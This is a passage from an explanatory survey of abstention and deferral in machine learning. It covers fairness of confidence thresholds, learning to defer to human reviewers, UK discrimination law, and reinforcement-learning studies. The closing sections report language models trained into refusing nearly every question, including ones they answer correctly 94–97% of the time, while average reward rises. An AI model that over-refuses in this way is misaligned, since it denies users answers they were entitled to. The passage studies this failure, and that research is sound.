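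Balanced error can also hide hard cases, because it covers only answered cases. Suppose a model declined 45 of the 50 patients with the rare disease and answered the five clearest cases correctly. Those 45 refusals would add only 4.5% of the cost $c$ to the objective, while the five answers would determine half of the balanced error. A developer who uses this score also needs to check coverage in each class.

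### Small subgroups

A group can also lose coverage because the model has data on too few of its members. Suppose a model estimates success rates from past records and answers only if there is at least a 95% probability that the true rate exceeds 80%. For a group of 1,000 people with 900 successes, that probability is almost 100%. For a group of ten with nine successes, it is only 68%, assuming that every rate was equally likely before the records were considered. The model therefore declines to answer for everyone in the smaller group, even though the observed rate is 90% in both.

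*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence thresholds abstain most on the smallest subgroups, which tend to be the minorities that fairness methods are meant to protect. Researchers usually check only broad groups, such as men and women, so they can miss high abstention rates among, say, older women in one occupation. The paper proposes using evidence from the broader groups that contain a small one, and abstaining only where the evidence rules out every definite prediction. This preserves coverage, but if the small group differs from the broader ones, it may replace an abstention with a wrong answer.

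*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) likewise warns that uncertainty concentrates in under-represented groups, so abstention is "far from a neutral fix". It also notes that selective classification can lower accuracy in the groups where it is already lowest, as in CelebA. A small group may therefore be excluded if the model's uncertainty reflects how little data it has on that group, or be subject to confident errors if the model treats the group like the majority.

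A confidence threshold can produce similar abstention rates across the groups that people usually check and uneven rates across others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether pupils will answer their next question correctly. With an overall abstention rate of 20%, three kinds of model abstained on 19–22% of cases for girls, boys and pupils with no stated gender. But the rate rose with age, from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The paper does not consider this unfair, because it found no group with more deferrals than the difficulty of its cases would explain. Difficulty may justify the extra abstentions, but older pupils still get fewer predictions, and an evaluator who checked only gender would miss this.

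### Training for the worst group

If unequal accuracy at full coverage is what makes thresholds unfair, developers can try to reduce it before setting one. Jones and colleagues tested group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid g\big]$$

This made accuracy much more similar across groups at full coverage. The groups' margin distributions also became more alike, although that isn't part of the objective. As coverage fell, the worst group's accuracy now rose on every dataset, at about the same rate as in the group-agnostic reference. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays.

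Some of the remaining confident errors came from wrong labels. On MultiNLI, accuracy in two groups dropped when the model answered very few cases. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident examples in those groups and found that 17 were mislabeled. An evaluator who sees a group's accuracy fall at very low coverage should therefore check the labels before attributing the errors to the model.

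Group DRO needs group labels in the training data, so it can't target a group no one has thought of, and it is hard to apply to thousands of small subgroups. Jones and colleagues leave the fairness of unequal coverage to future work, so their results show a remedy for confident errors but not necessarily for exclusion.

### Making confidence mean the same in every group

A more direct approach is to ensure that a confidence of 88% means the same thing for everyone. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, require the features a model learns to contain everything that group membership could reveal about the answer. If $\Phi(x)$ denotes those features and $D$ the group, then for any two groups $a$ and $b$,

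$$P(Y=1 \mid \Phi(x), D=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \Phi(x), D=b)$$

This condition, called sufficiency, allows a score that is calibrated within each group. Lee and colleagues prove that, with such a score, raising the threshold raises accuracy in every group. Each dropped band is then no more accurate than the cases above it in the same group, which is the condition Doku derived for a whole population.

Sufficiency training fits a separate predictor for each group on the shared features. For each case, it compares the performance of the predictor for the case's own group with that of a randomly chosen group's predictor, and penalises the difference. If the features already contain everything relevant, the predictors agree and the penalty is zero.

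The table shows the gap in precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) between two groups across all levels of coverage. The gap is the area between the groups' precision curves, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income from census data) | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| CivilComments | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
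| CheXpert | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

Sufficiency gave the smallest gap on all four datasets, while group DRO gave a larger gap than ordinary training on the X-rays. Accuracy fell little or not at all except on Adult, where the area under the overall accuracy-coverage curve fell from 0.931 to 0.887. Lee and colleagues had made that dataset unusually imbalanced by keeping only 50 examples of one combination of sex and income.

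Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Regression under Fairness Criteria*, extended the idea to models that predict quantities. They require every subgroup's error to fall as coverage falls. They prove that sufficiency guarantees this if the model predicts the average outcome for cases with the same features and uses the variance of those outcomes as its uncertainty. The expected squared error then equals the variance in every group, so declining the most uncertain cases removes those with the largest expected errors, regardless of group.

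These guarantees do not protect a group's coverage. In the normal-margin example, the model's answers for the weak group are wrong more than half the time at every level of confidence, so calibrating that group separately would first reverse those answers. A reversed answer with an original confidence of 1 would have a 62% chance of being right. An 88% chance would require an original confidence of 4, which occurs in about one in 10,000 of the group's cases. A threshold of 88% would therefore exclude virtually the whole weak group, while coverage for everyone else would rise from 70% to 81%. Calibration would replace the group's confident errors with abstentions, which is an improvement if someone competent takes the declined cases.

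Accuracy can also remain unequal among the answered cases. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out that, in classification generally, decisions made with a single threshold usually violate sufficiency, even if the score is perfectly calibrated in each group. If one group has many cases just above the threshold and another has most of its cases far above it, a "yes" is less reliable in the first group.

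A single recalibration for the whole population does even less. If it raises or lowers the model's stated probabilities without changing their order, the model still declines the same cases at any given coverage. Rabanser (2025) argues more generally in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot fix errors in how confidence ranks cases.

### Equal coverage and rules against harm

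A developer could instead reduce exclusion directly by giving each group its own threshold. In the example, equal coverage of 66% requires lowering the weak group's threshold from 1 to about 0.45. The weak group then gets 241 right answers, up from 106, but also 420 wrong ones, up from 227. Equalising coverage without improving the model mostly gives the weak group more wrong answers. Separate thresholds, unlike group DRO and sufficiency, also require knowing each person's group when the model is in use.

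*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) presents abstention more favourably. Fairness constraints usually make a classifier less accurate, and the paper uses abstention to reduce that loss, so that a classifier can be both fair and accurate on the cases it answers, though it declines more of them. According to the paper, using the same threshold for every group can also produce large differences in their error rates.

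Changing the confidence score may narrow a coverage gap without separate thresholds, but the best choice varies. *The Margin Knows the Background* compared two scores on three pretrained models that match images with text. On Waterbirds, the margin score left a larger coverage gap than the highest raw score for all three models. On NICO++, another image collection, the score with the smaller gap depended on overall coverage.

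In practice, abstention has not reliably made models fairer. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, found that letting models abstain reduced their error rate but did not make their predictions more balanced between demographic groups. In one comparison, methods that never abstained scored best on five of six fairness measures.

Another proposal is to forbid any abstention policy that lowers a group's accuracy. This rule depends on a confidence score that works within each group. In the normal-margin example, every threshold above zero lowers the weak group's accuracy below its initial 40.1%. A developer who kept that score could satisfy the rule by answering all 1,000 of the group's cases, 599 of them wrongly, or by declining some at random. The ordinary threshold breaks the rule but gives the group 372 fewer wrong answers.

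## What happens to people whose cases are deferred

Those 372 avoided errors help the weak group only if whoever takes the declined cases does better than the model would have. In that example, the threshold declines 667 of the weak group's cases, of which the model would have got 56% wrong, and 2,721 of everyone else's, of which it would have got 20% wrong. Suppose one reviewer takes all these cases and errs on 30% of them in both groups. Deferral then helps the weak group, where errors on the declined cases fall from 372 to 200, but harms everyone else, where they rise from 545 to 816.

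Real reviewers may also do better with some groups than with others, which learning to defer can in principle take into account.

### Three simulated decision-makers

Madras and colleagues tested this on two real datasets. COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016, contains records of American defendants. The model predicted who would reoffend, and the researchers compared black defendants with all others. Heritage Health contains patient records. The model predicted whether a patient had any of the illnesses in an index of mortality risk, and the researchers compared patients over and under 70.

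The decision-makers were neural networks trained with information that the model lacked. For COMPAS, this was whether the defendant later committed a violent offence, and for Heritage Health it was the patient's main type of illness. The basic decision-maker had an error rate of 24% on COMPAS and 16% on Heritage Health, compared with 29% and 21% for an ordinary model.

In the fairness experiments, Madras and colleagues added a measure of unfairness to the training loss as a penalty. They measured unfairness as the average difference between the groups in false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses.

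| Decision-maker | How the researchers simulated it | What the deferring model did |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, indifferent to fairness | Trained for accuracy alone | Offset some of the decision-maker's unfairness with its own predictions |
| Strongly biased | Rewarded in training for unequal error rates | Usually deferred fewer than 20% of cases, at different rates for the two groups |
| Inconsistent | Reversed 30% of decisions on younger defendants or male patients | Deferred more older defendants and women, and fewer younger defendants and men |

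With the first two decision-makers, learning to defer gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness than rejection learning, which uses a fixed penalty regardless of who makes the decision. The rejection-learning model deferred cases at about the same rates whether or not the decision-maker was biased.

The inconsistent decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model. If someone is normally right 76% of the time, reversing 30% of their decisions lowers their accuracy to about 60%. But the best systems still beat both the model and the decision-maker, and on COMPAS, accuracy kept improving until the model deferred about 40% of cases. The most accurate systems also did best for the worst-served of four subgroups, so the gains did not come at that subgroup's expense.

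The deferral rule can adapt in this way only if its input includes the whole case and not just the risk score, because a younger and an older defendant can have the same score.

The COMPAS simulation gives the decision-maker an advantage that a judge doesn't have. Anyone who reoffends violently has reoffended, so the decision-maker knows part of the answer in advance. *Unequal Uncertainty* points out that a person who predicts reoffending or loan default without the model has no better access to the future than the model does. As with other simulated experts, the inconsistent decision-maker's flaws were also easy to learn, because they depended on a single recorded attribute. We can't tell from the experiments how often a decision-maker's flaws would be this clear in real data.

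The fairness penalty is also limited in practice because it assumes the system has each patient's group label when in use, as Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) note in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*. Their own system needs these labels only in training. It has a separate predictor for each group, and another network uses the image to set the weight given to each predictor and to the clinician. They report better trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and clinicians' workload than methods that treat fairness and cooperation separately.

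### Simulated and real moderators

In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) compared simulated experts with real people on a similar task. Their system learns a classifier together with a rule that weights the classifier and each expert on each case, then combines their weighted answers into a decision. One fair version gives each group's errors equal importance in training, and another minimises the loss of the worst-served group.

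The task was to recognise offensive Twitter posts. The posts were grouped by whether a language model had classified them as African-American English. The first test used about 25,000 posts and 20 simulated moderators, 15 of whom were less accurate on African-American English and five on other posts. In the second, 170 paid online workers judged 1,471 posts, with about ten workers to each post. The table gives the accuracy of the final decisions.

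| System | Simulated: African-American English | Simulated: other posts | Real: African-American English | Real: other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 96% | 86% | 80% | 76% |
| Classifier and experts | 97% | 89% | 83% | 87% |
| Equal importance for each group | 98% | 92% | 81% | 87% |
| Training for the worst-served group | 97% | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Training for the worst-served group closed a ten-point gap when the moderators were simulated. With real workers, adding people helped both groups, but posts in African-American English went from four points ahead of other posts to four points behind. The versions trained for fairness did not change this. The margins of error on the real data were two to five points, so the reversal may be partly due to chance.

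The real workers may not have had biases that the system could learn. Of the 170 workers, 75 were more accurate on posts in African-American English, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, and 92 were more accurate on other posts, by an average of 8.5 points. But each worker judged only about 85 posts, so someone with the average worker's accuracy of 77% on both kinds of post would show a gap of about seven points by chance alone.

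Getting these results also took many people. When the system chose a small committee for each post, it matched the classifier only once the committee had about 60 members. A majority vote of everyone who had judged a post was right about 87% of the time, slightly more often than the trained system. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the system may need more past decisions from each person to learn what that person is good at.

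### How deferral can flatter a fairness score

Leaving cases out can make a system look fair as well as accurate. Fairness audits often compare groups on four measures: the two error rates above, the share of positive predictions that are right, and the share of negative predictions that are right. Earlier work by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if an outcome is more common in one group, a system with incomplete information can't equalise all four, except in trivial cases.

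*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) shows that deferral can partly get round this. The method starts with a risk score that means the same thing in every group. It then defers people at selected scores until those who remain have the same distribution of scores in each group. Any single threshold then equalises all four measures among the decided cases.

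Let $P_g(s)$ be the share of group $g$ with score $s$, and let $P^*(s)$ be the distribution that the method aims for. If it defers a share $\Delta_g$ of the group, the probability of deferring someone with score $s$ is

$$Q(s,g) = 1-(1-\Delta_g)\,\frac{P^*(s)}{P_g(s)}$$

Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients in each of two groups for a disease. In both groups, 80% of patients with a high score have the disease, as do 20% of those with a low score. The model sends high scorers for treatment and low scorers home. Half of group A and a fifth of group B have high scores.

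The formula defers 60% of group B to give it the same even split as group A. It defers 600 of the group's 800 low scorers and none of its high scorers.

| Cases counted | False positive rate | False negative rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, no one deferred | 20% | 20% | 200 of 1,000 |
| Group B, no one deferred | 6% | 50% | 200 of 1,000 |
| Group B, decided cases only | 20% | 20% | 80 of 400 |
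| All of group B, if the reviewer sends all 600 home | 6% | 50% | 200 of 1,000 |
| All of group B, if the reviewer errs on 30% | 27% | 24% | 260 of 1,000 |
| All of group B, if the reviewer is never wrong | 6% | 13% | 80 of 1,000 |

Among decided cases, the groups now look identical. But if the reviewer repeats what the model would have said, every patient in group B gets the same decision as before, and the system still misses half of those with the disease. The only change is that 600 people have waited for their decisions. A report on decided cases alone meets both conditions for hiding cases, because the deferred patients drop out of the score and fare no better than they would have with the model's answer. Accuracy on decided cases doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is 80% with or without deferral.

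On COMPAS, Canetti and colleagues had to defer many people to equalise the scores of 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants. They deferred 67% of the white defendants when they matched white defendants' scores to black defendants', about 60% of the black defendants when they matched in the other direction, and about 25% of each group when they deferred equal shares. Most of the people deferred had very high or very low scores, and Chow's rule would let the model decide those cases.

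A simpler version of the method defers people with middling scores and equalises only the reliability of positive and negative predictions. It deferred fewer than 20% of defendants, but its thresholds were much stricter for black defendants than for white ones.

Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that equality among decided cases does not guarantee that the whole process is fair. They describe leaving deferred cases out of the error rates as a value judgement and discuss two alternatives: counting every deferral as a correct decision, which may be reasonable if a highly accurate test follows, or counting every deferral as an error. In the hospital example, group B's false negative rate is 20% if deferred patients are left out, 13% if they count as correct and 50% if they count as errors. An evaluator would need the reviewer's actual decisions to know which figure is closest to the truth.

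### Who waits

Deferral can harm a person even if the eventual decision is right. Canetti and colleagues give examples of a defendant who stays in jail while the court arranges more hearings and a patient who must undergo invasive tests. They also point out that the burden can be unequal, since a delayed loan may hurt a poorer applicant more, even one who is very likely to repay.

Attempts to make a model's uncertainty fair can increase this inequality. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, which is larger when the model is less sure. A developer chooses a target, such as 90%, and adjusts the sets so that they contain the right answer at least that often. Researchers have proposed that fair sets should contain the right answer equally often in every group, which they call "equalized coverage". Coverage here means how often the sets contain the right answer, not how many cases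 the model answers.

*The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (2025) studies a system that decides cases with one possible answer and defers those with more than one. It compares using the same adjustment for everyone with using a separate adjustment for each group, on six datasets covering subjects such as income, credit and reoffending. Separate adjustments widened the gap in deferral rates between groups on all six. On German loan applications, the gap grew from 6 to 25 percentage points, and the system deferred 39% of one group and 14% of the other.

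Adjusting the sets separately for each group is meant to make them reliable enough in every group. But the gap between groups in how often the sets contained the right answer shrank on only two datasets and grew on three, including the German one. That dataset had just 200 test cases, and small samples make separate adjustment unreliable.

This extra deferral can protect people or burden them, depending on how accurate and how fast the review is. *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* notes that human review may catch the model's mistakes, but the delay may also cause a loan applicant to miss a temporary interest rate or a job applicant to lose the post to someone else. In one simulation, reviewers were right on 85% of cases in one group and 95% in the other. Separate adjustment then sent more of the first group's cases to review, which widened the gap in final accuracy by a factor of up to 2.2.

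Another simulation limited review capacity to 10% and automatically rejected anyone the reviewers could not reach. The accuracy gap between groups grew by about 40% compared with unlimited review, whichever adjustment the system used. The harm here comes from the default decision, which rejects people the model never rejected.

### What the reviewer sees

The examples so far treat a reviewer's accuracy as fixed, but it can depend on what the system shows them. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports randomised trials on three tasks in which people always made the final decision. Some participants worked without help, while others saw one of three kinds of prediction set. The researchers measured how much each kind of set improved accuracy on each group of cases, and defined disparate impact as the largest difference in improvement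 between groups.

The sets helped with some groups more than others, and this gap was wider with equalized coverage than with ordinary sets. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size. If the model is less accurate on one group, equalizing coverage makes that group's sets larger and the other group's smaller. A list of two possible diagnoses helps a doctor more than a list of six, so the people whose cases were already easier gain the most. The researchers recommend giving every group sets of similar size instead.

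Reviewers may also behave differently when they know that a model has deferred a case to them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 photographs that a model had deferred. Twenty came with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, 20 with both, and 20 with neither.

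Telling people about the deferral without showing them the prediction significantly improved their accuracy. Knowing about the deferral may have prompted them to look harder, while seeing the prediction could pull them towards a wrong answer. This matters for training as well as for deciding what to show people. Most learning-to-defer experiments use answers from people who didn't know they were part of such a system, so the model may learn a wrong estimate of how accurate people will be when it defers to them.

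The design of the test made the model's predictions especially unhelpful. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model was right on half of them, which is no better than a coin toss. But participants had reason to trust the model, because it had been right on nine of the ten examples they practised on first. A prediction that is right on 70% of deferred cases might be worth showing.

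### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

A bank or court that wants a person to decide uncertain cases can either withhold the model's prediction or show it with a warning, an approach *Unequal Uncertainty* calls "selective friction". The paper compares the two options under United Kingdom law and argues for the warning.

Its main concern is indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. This occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation can't justify the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A threshold for withholding uncertain predictions applies to everyone, but if a lender has less data on some ethnic groups, applicants from those groups will more often get a slower manual review, whose result depends more on the individual loan officer.

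The lender could reply that it is trying to prevent mistakes, but it would have to show that unaided review prevents them and that no less discriminatory measure would work. *Unequal Uncertainty* lists three alternatives: recalibrating the model, setting separate thresholds for different groups, and showing the prediction with a warning. The advantage of a warning is that every applicant goes through the same process and the loan officer still sees the prediction.

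According to the paper, direct discrimination is an unlikely basis for a claim against either design. UK law allows almost no defence to direct discrimination, but the unequal treatment must be because of the protected characteristic. A model's uncertainty also depends on the quality of the data and how well the model fits them, so its link to any one characteristic is probably too weak to meet that requirement.

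A warning can still make things worse, most troublingly when a model tentatively recommends a loan and an officer sees the warning and refuses the loan. The officer may have information that the model lacks, or may be prejudiced. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites research by Angelova and colleagues in which most human overrides were either no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. If warnings lead officers to overrule favourable predictions more often for some groups, this design could also be unlawful.

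People may also follow the prediction despite the warning. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing if the scores came with written warnings about the tool's limitations. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that these warnings are unlikely to make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and the score they have seen still influences them.

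The case for withholding rests on this influence, and the wildlife experiment supports it. People did better with the note alone than with both messages, a condition that closely resembles selective friction. The legal preference for a warning is therefore weakest where an uncertain prediction carries little information, because showing it risks misleading the reviewer for almost no benefit. But the experiment involved no applicants who had to wait and no groups that a reviewer might treat differently. *Unequal Uncertainty* treats the effect of warnings on the quality of decisions as an open question.

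Public bodies have a further duty to investigate such effects before they adopt a system. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. A police force that buys a risk model would similarly need to ask whether the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate for each group.

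Another recent law could encourage organisations to add a reviewer who changes very little. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most fully automated decisions, provided people can get information about the decision, contest it and ask for human intervention. These safeguards don't apply if a person was already meaningfully involved. A lender could therefore try to avoid them by having an officer approve the model's recommendations after a perfunctory review, and the applicant might then lose the right to a proper one.

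To discourage this, *Unequal Uncertainty* recommends recording the model's uncertainty, whether the system showed a warning or withheld the prediction, and whether the reviewer agreed with the model and why. If the records also included applicants' groups and eventual outcomes, an auditor could check whether reviewers overrule favourable predictions more often for some groups, and how often they are right to do so.

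## How reinforcement learning can teach a language model to stop answering

When a bank's model defers a loan application, an officer still decides it. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" usually leaves the user with no answer, so it should decline only when answering would probably do more harm than good. Many developers try to teach this with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question, a grader gives each response a reward, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.

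The usual reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, answering has an expected reward of $q-\lambda(1-q)$, which is better than declining when $q$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This is Chow's rule with the kind of penalty that Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 4.5 gives 82%. A model that followed the threshold exactly would get the highest possible average reward, but training only adjusts the model's parameters in small steps towards higher reward. Che and colleagues show that these steps can lead to a model that declines almost everything.

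### Why training can overshoot

In their analysis, the model answers a question with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is a score it computes from the question. Developers usually add an anchor, a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. The anchor uses a measure of distance called KL divergence and is meant to stop training from changing the model too much. If the original score was $v_0$, the push on $v$ from one question is

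$$\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,\Big[\,q-\lambda(1-q)\;-\;\beta\,(v-v_0)\Big]$$

The bracket contains the push from the reward and the anchor's pull back towards the original model, and the factor in front multiplies both. That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. So a model that almost always declines gets very little signal to start answering again, even on questions it would get right, and the anchor's pull is too weak to bring it back.

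If every question had its own separate score, this would only slow training down. Each score would settle where the bracket is zero, and with a weak anchor nearly every decision would be correct. But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training it to decline hard questions can also lower the scores of easy ones.

Suppose the penalty is 4.5, and the model has a 25% chance of being right on 80% of the training questions and a 95% chance on the other 20%.

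| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.36 |
| Decline everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy fifth | +0.15 |

Lowering every score together achieves 94% of the possible improvement. To gain the remaining 6%, the model must answer the easy questions again, but by then the training signal to do so is weak. A developer who watches the average reward sees it rise towards zero while the model stops answering. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time.

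The anchor can't prevent this, because the penalty for declining everything is limited. If a model originally answered 88% of questions, declining all of them produces a KL divergence of about 2.1. At a typical penalty strength of 0.01, that subtracts 0.02 points of reward. In the example, a model that originally answered 88% of each kind of question would gain about 2.1 points by declining everything. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would make the penalty grow without limit as the share of questions answered approached zero, but standard training doesn't do this.

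The collapse needs three conditions:

1. Answering every question would lose points on average, because the model's average chance of being right is below the threshold.
2. The decision to answer depends on a signal with a limited range that all questions share.
3. The model itself chooses whether to decline during training, instead of a threshold being applied to its output afterwards.

Removing any one of these three prevents the collapse in the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse. Even with all three, the model can eventually learn to separate easy questions from hard ones, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the required separation.

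### How group normalisation moves the threshold

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, adds a different error. It samples a group of $G$ responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response.

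When the model rarely answers, a typical group that contains an answer has just one, along with $G-1$ refusals. If the answer's reward is $r$, the group's average is $r/G$ and its standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the answer's advantage is

$$\frac{r - r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \pm\sqrt{G-1}$$

The size of the reward cancels out, so with eight responses, a correct answer has an advantage of 2.6 and a wrong one has −2.6, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. Training then encourages answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, whatever threshold the developer intended.

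With a penalty of 4.5, this affects questions that the model has a 50–82% chance of answering correctly. The developer wants the model to decline these questions, but training encourages it to answer them once answers have become rare. While answers are common, the original penalty still discourages them. The two effects balance at an answering rate of around $1/G$, so the group size $G$ determines how often the model answers these questions. When Che and colleagues trained only a small answer-or-decline component on top of a fixed model, changing the penalty did not change the direction or speed of learning while answers were rare, as the formula predicts.

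### Declining questions the model could still answer

Che and colleagues then trained all 1.5 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. Of these, 80% were questions the model usually got wrong and 20% were questions it got right at least 90% of the time. The penalty was 4.5. The model had to begin with one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so the researchers could read its probability of answering directly. Their training method did not use group normalisation, so that cannot be the cause.

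The researchers tracked 500 other questions that the model could answer well. In all three runs, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. They collected 256 forced answers per question at each check, enough to confirm that accuracy on at least 432 of the 500 questions stayed above the 82% threshold throughout.

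These questions meet both conditions for being hidden. Each refusal counts as a harmless zero in the average reward, but the user loses an answer that would almost certainly have been right.

To find the cause, Che and colleagues repeated the runs with the same anchor and random choices but without the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the 500 questions stayed at 1.000 at every check, so the reward signal from the hard questions had pushed the model to decline. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the anchor's gradient was below $2\times10^{-10}$. In the comparison run, the reward gradient was 108.

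A seven-billion-parameter model started out more cautious, answering 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to decline. Its median probability of answering also collapsed within ten training steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median recovered to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model still declined many questions it could answer. This was a single run, and a developer with a normal training budget might have stopped long before the recovery.

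The experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how often it happens in practice. Both models come from the same family, and the researchers chose a training mix that met the first condition. They didn't test refusals phrased as ordinary sentences.

### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse with ordinary refusals. They used GRPO, with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Before training, Llama answered 39% of the questions correctly. This was below the 50% threshold, so answering every question would have lost points.

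Gao and colleagues explain the collapse by which responses appear together in a group. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, so refusing always earns the higher reward in them. These groups outnumber those that contain both a refusal and a correct answer, so training pushes the model towards refusing before it has learned to answer better. They call this the "abstention trap". With a batch size of 64, the model soon refused every question. All the rewards in a group were then equal, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. Even if the model had a 1% chance of answering in each response, 92% of groups of eight would contain only refusals.

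The proposed remedy, KARL, changes the reward for refusing depending on whether any of the eight responses in a group is correct. If at least one is correct, a refusal earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, a refusal earns +1. In the first stage, half the training data instead uses an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which gives refusals no advantage in groups without a correct answer. The second stage uses the new reward on all the data.

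Gao and colleagues compared this with several other methods, including the one from *R-Tuning* (2023), which replaces the answers to questions a model is unsure about with "I don't know" and then trains the model on these as ordinary examples. They tested the models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions that differs from the training data in subject and format. These are the results for Llama, with selective accuracy calculated from the other columns.

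| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 0.3% | 18.0% | 81.9% |
| R-Tuning | 10.3% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 84.4% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 82.4% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 82.4% |
| Three-way reward | 71.9% | 18.1% | 10.0% | 87.8% |
| KARL | 80.0% | 9.1% | 10.9% | 88.0% |

R-Tuning cut wrong answers from 18.0% to 1.9%, but it also cut correct answers from 81.7% to 10.3%. Selective accuracy, the share of attempted answers that were correct, rose by less than three points. Declining 88% of the questions at random would have reduced errors almost as much, so the refusals carried little information about which answers were wrong.

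KARL kept far more correct answers, but partly by allowing more errors. On all four datasets, KARL's Llama gave more wrong answers than the version trained with the three-way reward. A model that is right only 20% of the time on a question has an 83% chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right, and when it does, the reward discourages refusing. With a 50% threshold, the model would decline such a question.

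The paper's overall score also favours moderate abstention. If $T$ is the share of correct answers and $U$ the share of refusals, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{reliability} = T + U(1-U)$$

The score's second term is largest when the model declines half the questions. Beyond that point, replacing a wrong answer with a refusal lowers the score. For Qwen on Natural Questions, training with KARL scored 51.3 and training with the three-way reward scored 26.0. The KARL model answered 26.3% of questions correctly and 24.2% wrongly, while the three-way model answered 11.9% correctly and 5.1% wrongly. If a correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the three-way model scores 6.8 points per hundred questions and the KARL model 2.1. Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

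When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage of training, the model stopped refusing altogether. The second stage couldn't restore refusals because the model never produced one to reward.

Search agents, which look for evidence before they answer, can also learn to stop answering. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small fixed reward for refusing. A reward of 0.05 should make refusing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below 5%, but at that reward an agent without prior training in search refused 99.9% of questions. With no reward for refusing, the same kind of agent learned to answer 49% correctly. Refusing is easier to learn than a multi-step search, so the agent may have settled on it before it learned to search. Once answers were rare, group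 normalisation could have made this behaviour harder to reverse by raising the effective threshold for answering from 5% to 50%.

An agent that first learned from 5,000 examples of successful searches did not stop answering. Even with a reward of 0.20 for refusing, it declined only 24% of questions, and it was right on 65% of those it answered. So the same type of reward can produce very different behaviour depending on what the model can do when reinforcement learning starts.

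### Fewer errors without a collapse

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with GRPO and a penalty of 1. On CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B with access to retrieved documents improved from 48.8% to 56.6% correct, and its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. It still answered 76% of the questions. During training, refusals became more common in groups of sampled answers with no correct answer and less common in groups that had one, as the reward was designed to achieve.

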